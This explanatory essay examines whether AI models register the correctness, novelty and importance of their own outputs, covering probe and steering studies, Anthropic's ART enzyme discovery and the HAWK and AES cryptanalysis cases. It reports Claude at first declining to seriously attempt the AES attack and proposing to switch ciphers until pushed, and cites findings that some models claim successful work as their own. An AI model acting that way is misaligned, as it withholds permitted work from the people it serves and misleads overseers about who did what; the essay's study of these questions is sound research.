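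In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) probed a model slightly later, after it had started reasoning but before it had stated an answer. The model runs the same 48 layers four times for each token, so a probe can read the computation at several stages. For each question, it had to judge from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

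In an earlier test by Kirin, the probe read everything up to the line marked "final answer". By then, 56 percent of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion, so the probe could have been checking a conclusion rather than predicting one. The new test used only the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet reached a conclusion. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the same tokens.

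Much of this advantage disappeared when Kirin combined token probabilities with simple facts about each question, such as how many steps the proof needed. In a second set of 1,164 questions, this combination gave 0.681 and the hidden states gave 0.683. Combining all of these gave 0.734, but the true improvement could be zero.

Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs, so it was detecting more than difficulty. In a larger set, it did so in 76 percent of pairs where the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the right one, but in only 52 percent of the others, which is close to chance. The probe may therefore have been detecting haste, which can make a mistake more likely without the model knowing that its answer will be wrong.

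The visible text also contained much of the signal. A separate language model, trained to predict success from the same 48 tokens, scored 0.770 on the first set, about the same as the probe. Its score fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each answer by its first stated conclusion instead of its last, while the probe still performed well. But on the second set, which was labelled by first conclusions from the start, this model matched the probe at choosing between answers to the same question.

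### What else a probe may be reading

Surface features of a finished answer can also predict whether it is right. In one test, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that ten such features predicted correctness on new data at least as well as probes did. It also found that labels assigned by rough rules can create a false signal. If a marking rule rejects long answers, for example, a probe can learn to detect length and appear to detect errors. The probe will still pass a test on new data if the same rule labels that data.

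Probes also often fail when the subject changes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe for each of several tasks and found that most pairs of probes relied on very different directions in the hidden states. A probe worked on another task only when the two tasks' directions were similar. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, found that earlier results, often based on artificial true and false statements, held up only partly and were hard to extend to statements models had generated themselves. One exception is the Llama model in Kazei's study, which kept about 81 percent of its advantage when the probe moved between sets of factual questions.

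A probe that fails to transfer to a new subject may still have found something real in the subject it was trained on, just as a chemist who can tell a good catalyst from a bad one may be useless at judging legal arguments. But such failures make probes hard to trust on new discoveries, since a probe trained on school mathematics may be detecting something absent from a research proof.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained two probes to predict whether a model's answers were right, one on that model's hidden states and one on a different model's. When the other model was strong, using the first model's own hidden states gave effectively no advantage. This doesn't show that the first model lacks knowledge, since both models could know that an answer is wrong. But it suggests that the probe on the first model's hidden states detects a judgment any capable model could make about the question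 and answer, rather than a private record of how the first model arrived at the answer.

### Testing whether the model uses the signal

If u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, researchers can steer the model by adding some amount α of it to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αu

They can also remove the direction, which is called ablation:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

If the model uses the signal, adding the probe's direction to its activations should change its behaviour in the way the probe predicts. Adding a random vector of the same size is a useful control, because any large disturbance can change a model's output.

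Kazei found that adding the refusal direction to Qwen's hidden state made 97 percent of replies that would have been wrong start with words typical of a refusal, up from 10 percent. Only 30 percent became refusals, and making the model begin with those words had about the same effect. The direction seems to control how a reply opens, not what the model knows. Adding the correctness direction had no comparable effect, and pushing forwards or backwards along it made little difference to the result.

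Other attempts to improve answers have mostly failed. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction and saw no consistent change in success. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) studied six diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly refining a whole draft. Probes could detect correctness in all six but were not consistently better than the models' confidence, and steering did not reliably improve the answers.

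*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more positive results. Steering models along most subject-specific directions made them more truthful, though steering along a general truth direction made them less truthful. Steering had a small effect when a model initially favoured the wrong answer and a much larger one when it was already confident in the right answer.

If a push doesn't improve the answer, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use a correctness signal. Someone can know that a proof is wrong without being able to repair it, and no single push could supply a missing fact. A more revealing test would be whether the push changes how the model treats its answer, for instance whether it withholds the answer, checks it again or warns the user.

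Kumaran found that in Gemma 4, the direction that predicted whether the model would give or withhold its answer was almost at right angles to the direction for correctness. Steering along a part of the confidence signal separate from the token probabilities changed how often the model withheld answers. Whether Gemma gave an answer therefore depended at least partly on something other than whether the answer was right. Asvin G. and Lindsey had found a similar separation in Llama, whose readable record of its own uncertainty had almost no effect on its output.

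### Probes as late experts

Researchers train a probe after the fact, using answers that someone else has marked. The hidden states date from when the model produced its answer, but the interpretation comes later and from outside the model. A probe therefore resembles Joseph Bomstein's late comparison of the ampicillin spectra in *Silvestri v. Grant*. The spectra dated from 1962, and the comparison proved what Bristol had made but not what anyone had recognized at the time.

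The probe is better evidence in one respect, because researchers can remove the signal and rerun the model. Nobody could rerun Bristol's laboratory without the infrared curves to see whether its chemists would still have sorted the samples into two forms. If removing the signal changed what the model did, that would come closer to showing recognition.

### Probes for novelty and importance

As of December 2026, no published probe appears to test whether a model registers the novelty or importance of its own output. In the closest studies, models assess other people's work.

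*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) used 1,381 research ideas that experts had rated for novelty from 1 to 5. Models received each idea with related papers. When asked for a rating, they mostly chose the middle of the scale, even when their reasoning included the same points as the experts'. The researchers instead let a model reason, used a probe to predict the rating from its final hidden state, and gave that prediction back to the model to explain.

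They graded the results by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each rating and averages the scores across the five ratings. The best prompted model scored 17.1 out of 100, while the probes scored 20.0 to 25.2. Random guessing in proportion to how common each rating is would score about 20, so even the best probe was only slightly better than chance. The models were also given the related papers, so the test measured how well they could compare texts rather than whether they could recognize an unfamiliar idea as new.

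*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) trained a probe to detect text that a model had memorized, though at first the probe also flagged stock phrases such as "Click here to...". Such a probe could show that a supposed discovery is a copy, but not that it is new, since a model can produce a result it never memorized even though someone published it decades ago. DABUS's novelty label had the same limitation.

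*How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues, 2026) had Gemma 2 models summarize published computer science papers and used features of the models' hidden states to predict citations, as a measure of importance. The features separated the top quarter of papers from the bottom quarter with 65 to 72 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 65 percent for a conventional text classifier.

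Some of the most useful features detected whether a paper was a survey and whether it named popular technologies such as big data or cloud computing. Both traits help a paper get cited, but detecting them would be little help in spotting an important result that nobody had thought to look for. A paper announcing molecule 612 would not be a survey, and if the drug belonged to an unfashionable class, such a probe might rank the paper near the bottom.

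## AI discoveries and judgements of novelty and importance

AI agents that work on a scientific problem for hours or days leave a transcript of what they wrote, which programs they ran and what they did next. If an agent makes a discovery, researchers can use the transcript to check whether it treated that result differently from its other results, and whether it did so before any person pointed it out.

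### A repeat pattern in viral DNA

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system includes a reverse transcriptase, the type of enzyme disputed in *Invitrogen*. A partner gene and a long array of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, are beside the gene for the enzyme. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, and compared it to CRISPR, which biologists also first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA.

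*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team gave Claude one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task while a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

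ART came from a side investigation. An agent was reading raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye". According to Constantin, it then counted the repeats, looked for similar ones in known systems and checked published research before writing its report. The agent also called the DNA "spectacular", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

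An agent singled out the repeats first, and people became involved when they read the reports. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic's technical report on what happened next: "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code." People also did the laboratory work and decided to announce ART. The abstract of that report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, places ART "among the top candidates" but doesn't specify whether agents or people ranked them. Anthropic announced that its scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely", which fits the record better.

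People had also narrowed the search before it began. Yoon and colleagues explain that bacterial reverse transcriptases often work with a partner protein and with RNA encoded nearby, so the DNA next to such an enzyme was a promising place to look. But a conventional search program sorts its finds by features someone listed in advance, so it misses anomalies that fit none of them. The researchers wanted to know whether a model reading the data could notice such an anomaly, and the transcript suggests that one did.

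The transcript is good evidence that the agent knew what it had found, at least as a structure. It described the array while looking at the sequence, and counted the repeats before reporting them. This is the kind of connection between result and belief that the court wanted in *Invitrogen*. Yoon and colleagues also attribute the behavior to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, so the remark apparently came from how the model processed the sequence. But such signals would presumably also respond to a CRISPR array that biologists catalogued decades ago, so they don't show that the model registered ART as new or important.

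### Whether the pattern was new

Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but said Claude appeared to be the first to notice the array and the partner protein. Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this in The New York Times. He said the finding matched his team's work and that the team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to the version republished in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

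Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons" after the unusually large viruses that carry them. The team had not published its findings, but Bot Mutiny quotes Mestre as saying, "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago." Another scientist, Seth Shipman, said many people in the field knew about these systems.

If they are right, biologists already knew of the pattern but had not published it. The agent could not have learned this from its literature search, since no search finds an unpublished dissertation. Its judgement of novelty may therefore have been reasonable but wrong. Human inventors are often in the same position, and *MacMillan v. Moffett* did not require them to know that their idea was new.

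Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained Claude on his team's conversations, which raises the separate question of authorship. If Claude had learned of the repeats that way, the agent would have been partly remembering another scientist's finding, and Anthropic would be in a position like Honeywell's with the Russian process. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. Recul reports that Mestre later told CNN he was not alleging deliberate copying and could not demonstrate it. He thought it more likely that prior knowledge and human direction had played a larger part than Anthropic's word "autonomous" implied.

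The published transcript excerpt can't show whether the agent found the repeats in the DNA or recalled them from its training data. The agent said it saw them "by eye", but it might have said so in either case. A better test would be to give the same model the enzyme's sequence without the neighboring DNA and ask what lies beside it. If it described an array of 200-letter repeats, its training data probably included them. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence of the opposite, since models often hold information that they don't produce when asked.

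### Whether it is important

Nobody yet knows what ART does. Anthropic's laboratory found that the cell produces distinct short RNAs from the array, and in published data from one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. That suggests the repeats have some use. But the researchers have not shown that the enzyme is active, and there is no evidence that the system edits genes.

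The biologist Lucas Harrington argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Feng Zhang, whose laboratory won the CRISPR patent interference, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating.

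These opinions are compatible, because a finding can be promising before anyone knows whether it is important. The agent, too, could only have been judging promise when it called the finding "spectacular". It had some basis for that judgement, since Anthropic says that only a handful of known systems share ART's features and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA.

The model also had a precedent in the history of CRISPR, since its training text must have contained many accounts of how odd repeats near a group of genes turned out to matter. A human biologist would rely on the same precedent. But a judge that recognizes importance only by resemblance to past discoveries will miss results that matter for unfamiliar reasons, as DABUS would miss any kind of importance not on its preset list.

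### When people set the goal

Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described a case in which the agents had much less to judge. It concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message) designed to resist quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology was considering HAWK as a standard. A researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography set a group of agents to find an attack on it.

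HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. The agents found one, which reduced the expected computation needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

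Two agents had started on the key idea. One rejected it as infeasible, while the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until both agreed that the attack was effective. Saying that "the model" recognized the idea is therefore too simple. If only the first agent had considered it, the transcript would have shown a model producing the central step of a successful attack and then rejecting it.

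The agents then wrote programs to run the whole attack and check it. The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server for the smallest version. Anyone can generate a key, run the attack and see whether it recovers the key.

The agents did not have to work out for themselves that this was important, because a person had asked them to attack HAWK and a published proof had already shown how useful the symmetry would be. The remaining question was whether the attack worked, which a computer could check.

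The same Anthropic post describes a mathematical result that was harder to check. The 128-bit version of AES, a widely used cipher, scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study weaker versions with fewer rounds. The best attack of its kind on seven rounds had to try 256 values at one stage and look up each one in a prepared table. Claude found a mathematical "fingerprint" that is the same for all 256 values, so the attack no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but together with other improvements it made the attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still impractical, because the attacker would need to have 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted.

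At first, Claude would not seriously try. It wrote that AES was the most-studied cipher of its kind and that there was "nothing easy to find". The researcher pushed it to look for new ideas, rejected its proposal to switch to another cipher, and told it the result had to be worth publishing. Three days after the last of these messages, Claude found the fingerprint, which it called a Möbius Bridge.

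Anthropic published Claude's reasoning from that session. After reviewing what earlier agents had tried, Claude proposed and rejected several ideas before reaching this one. It tested the idea mathematically and by computer, and wrote a report that later agents used to develop the attack. Claude had picked out this idea from several before any person had seen it. But the researcher had set the standard of importance by repeatedly turning down easy results, and Claude's first judgement of what was worth attempting had been wrong.

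Claude developed this attack in about a week. Nobody can run it in full, so two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

### Why an unsought finding is a harder test

When people set the goal, an agent can infer from its instructions which results matter. An agent told to break HAWK can assume that any working attack is important, without judging for itself what the world needs. When an agent finds something it wasn't looking for, it has to see that the result matters for a purpose nobody mentioned, and it often has to interrupt its assigned work to pursue it.

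ART falls between the two. The brief asked for new reverse transcriptase systems, though nobody had asked for an array of repeats. An agent that found such a system therefore had a reason to report it, however it judged the repeats.

For a cleaner test, researchers could ask two groups of agents to attack an experimental cipher. The first group's files would include evidence of a serious flaw in a widely used cipher, and the second group's would include evidence of an equally serious flaw in a cipher that nobody uses. If both groups often reported the flaw, the agents would be good at noticing flaws, but only a higher reporting rate in the first group would suggest that they had registered importance.

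### Picking one result out of many

Most searches produce far more failures than discoveries, and this makes even a good judge unreliable. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is important. A judge flags 90 percent of the important outputs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Out of a million outputs, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
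| Unimportant | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| All | 50,850 | 949,150 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 flags are right, or 1.8 percent. In general,

share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of outputs that are important, c is the share of important ones the judge catches, and f is the share of unimportant ones it wrongly flags.

The flags are still useful, because a flagged output is about 18 times more likely to be important than one picked at random. But someone checking the flagged outputs would investigate 56 or 57 for each important one. The judge could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,100 unimportant outputs if half the flags were to be right.

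A second judge helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If it has the same error rates and reviews the flagged outputs, 24 percent of those it also flags will be important. If a third independent judge flags them too, the figure rises to 85 percent. If the second judge always repeats the first one's mistakes, the figure stays at 1.8 percent. Anthropic's agents had reviewers, but a reviewer that runs on the same model may overrate outputs because of the same irrelevant features. The two agents that disagreed about HAWK show that copies of a model don't always reach the same judgement, but one disagreement is little evidence of how often they make the same mistake.

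HAWK largely avoids this problem because the chance f that a faulty attack recovers a secret key by luck is almost zero. Nearly every success is therefore real, however many failed ideas came before it. There is no comparable test for whether a strange piece of DNA is important.

In biology, the test is usually an experiment, and people often choose what to test. *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes a project in which models produced about 700,000 designs for a virus that infects bacteria. Researchers made the DNA for the 285 that looked most promising, and 16 of those (5.6 percent) produced working viruses. Nobody knows how many of the untested designs would have worked. The models produced the 16 working viruses, but the researchers identified them by choosing which designs to test and looking for clear spots in the Petri dishes.

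The agents in the ART search filed only 19 reports after examining thousands of candidates. This suggests that they were selective, but it doesn't show that they chose the right findings. To test their choices, biologists could review the 19 findings mixed with 19 that the agents had passed over, without knowing which were which.

### How good the judges are

Published tests suggest that models perform well below the hypothetical judge that catches 90 percent. When Schopf and colleagues asked models to rate the novelty of research ideas, even the best probe did only slightly better than chance. McCoubrey and colleagues could separate highly cited papers from little-cited ones with at most 72 percent accuracy. If 1 paper in 1,000 were important, and a classifier with that accuracy were right equally often about important and unimportant papers, only about 1 in 390 of the papers it flagged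 would be important. Real searches could be harder, because McCoubrey and colleagues compared only the top and bottom quarters of papers.

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, the computer scientist King (2026) says he thinks people are still better than AI at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". His assessment carries some weight because he helped to build Adam, a robot that made discoveries about yeast by choosing and running its own experiments. But it is an expert's opinion from a survey of the field, not a test result.

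A model may find it harder to judge its own work than other people's. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested greatly overestimated how many finished programs would work. This shows that they were optimistic about code from the same model, but not that they favored it, because they did not also assess code from other sources.

Researchers could measure favoritism by showing a model the same result twice, once as its own work and once as another laboratory's, and comparing its ratings of importance. Wang and colleagues found that some models tend to claim successful work as their own, so researchers would have to assign the authorship themselves. If they let such a model say which results were its own, it would seem to favor its own work only because it had claimed the best results.

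### Conduct as evidence

Since models' stated judgements are unreliable, what an agent does with a result may be better evidence. Four kinds of conduct would count towards recognition, but each has an innocent explanation:

| Conduct | Innocent explanation | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| It remarks, unprompted, that a result is special | It praises most results | Count such remarks about ordinary results |
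| It runs a costly check | It has instructions to check everything | Compare what it spent on other results |
| It changes its plan | The old plan had run out, or it often wanders | Rerun it without the result |
| It reports to someone | Every task ends with a report | See whether it reports dull results as readily |

The agent that found ART did all four to some extent. It called the DNA spectacular, counted and compared the repeats, followed a side path and filed a report. The remark about the DNA is the easiest to check, because Anthropic has the transcripts of all 949 sessions. It would be informative if agents used words like "spectacular" in only five sessions, but much less so if they used them almost habitually, in 400.

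A novelty check is evidence that a model appreciates its result only if the model itself chose to run the check. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic required Claude to make sure that its protein designs were original. That can establish that a design is new, but it doesn't show that Claude would have wondered about this without being told to. The literature search for ART would be better evidence if the agent had not searched the literature when its finds were less interesting.

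Researchers can test why an agent changed its plan by rerunning it with different evidence, which no court could do with a chemist. They could return the agent to the moment before it read the DNA beside the enzyme and replace the repeats with ordinary DNA of the same length. If the agent still pursued the stretch and filed an excited report, the repeats were not the reason. They could also replace the repeats with a familiar CRISPR array. If the agent was just as excited, that would suggest it was responding to repeats in general, whether or not they were new.

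A report is weak evidence that an agent appreciates a finding if the agent gives up nothing by sending it, as when it files its nineteenth report. Bristol's request to the Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, committed the company to a particular form of ampicillin. Researchers could make reports stronger evidence by allowing each group of agents only one. The agents would then have to rank their findings before any person had seen them, and later experiments could show whether they had chosen well.
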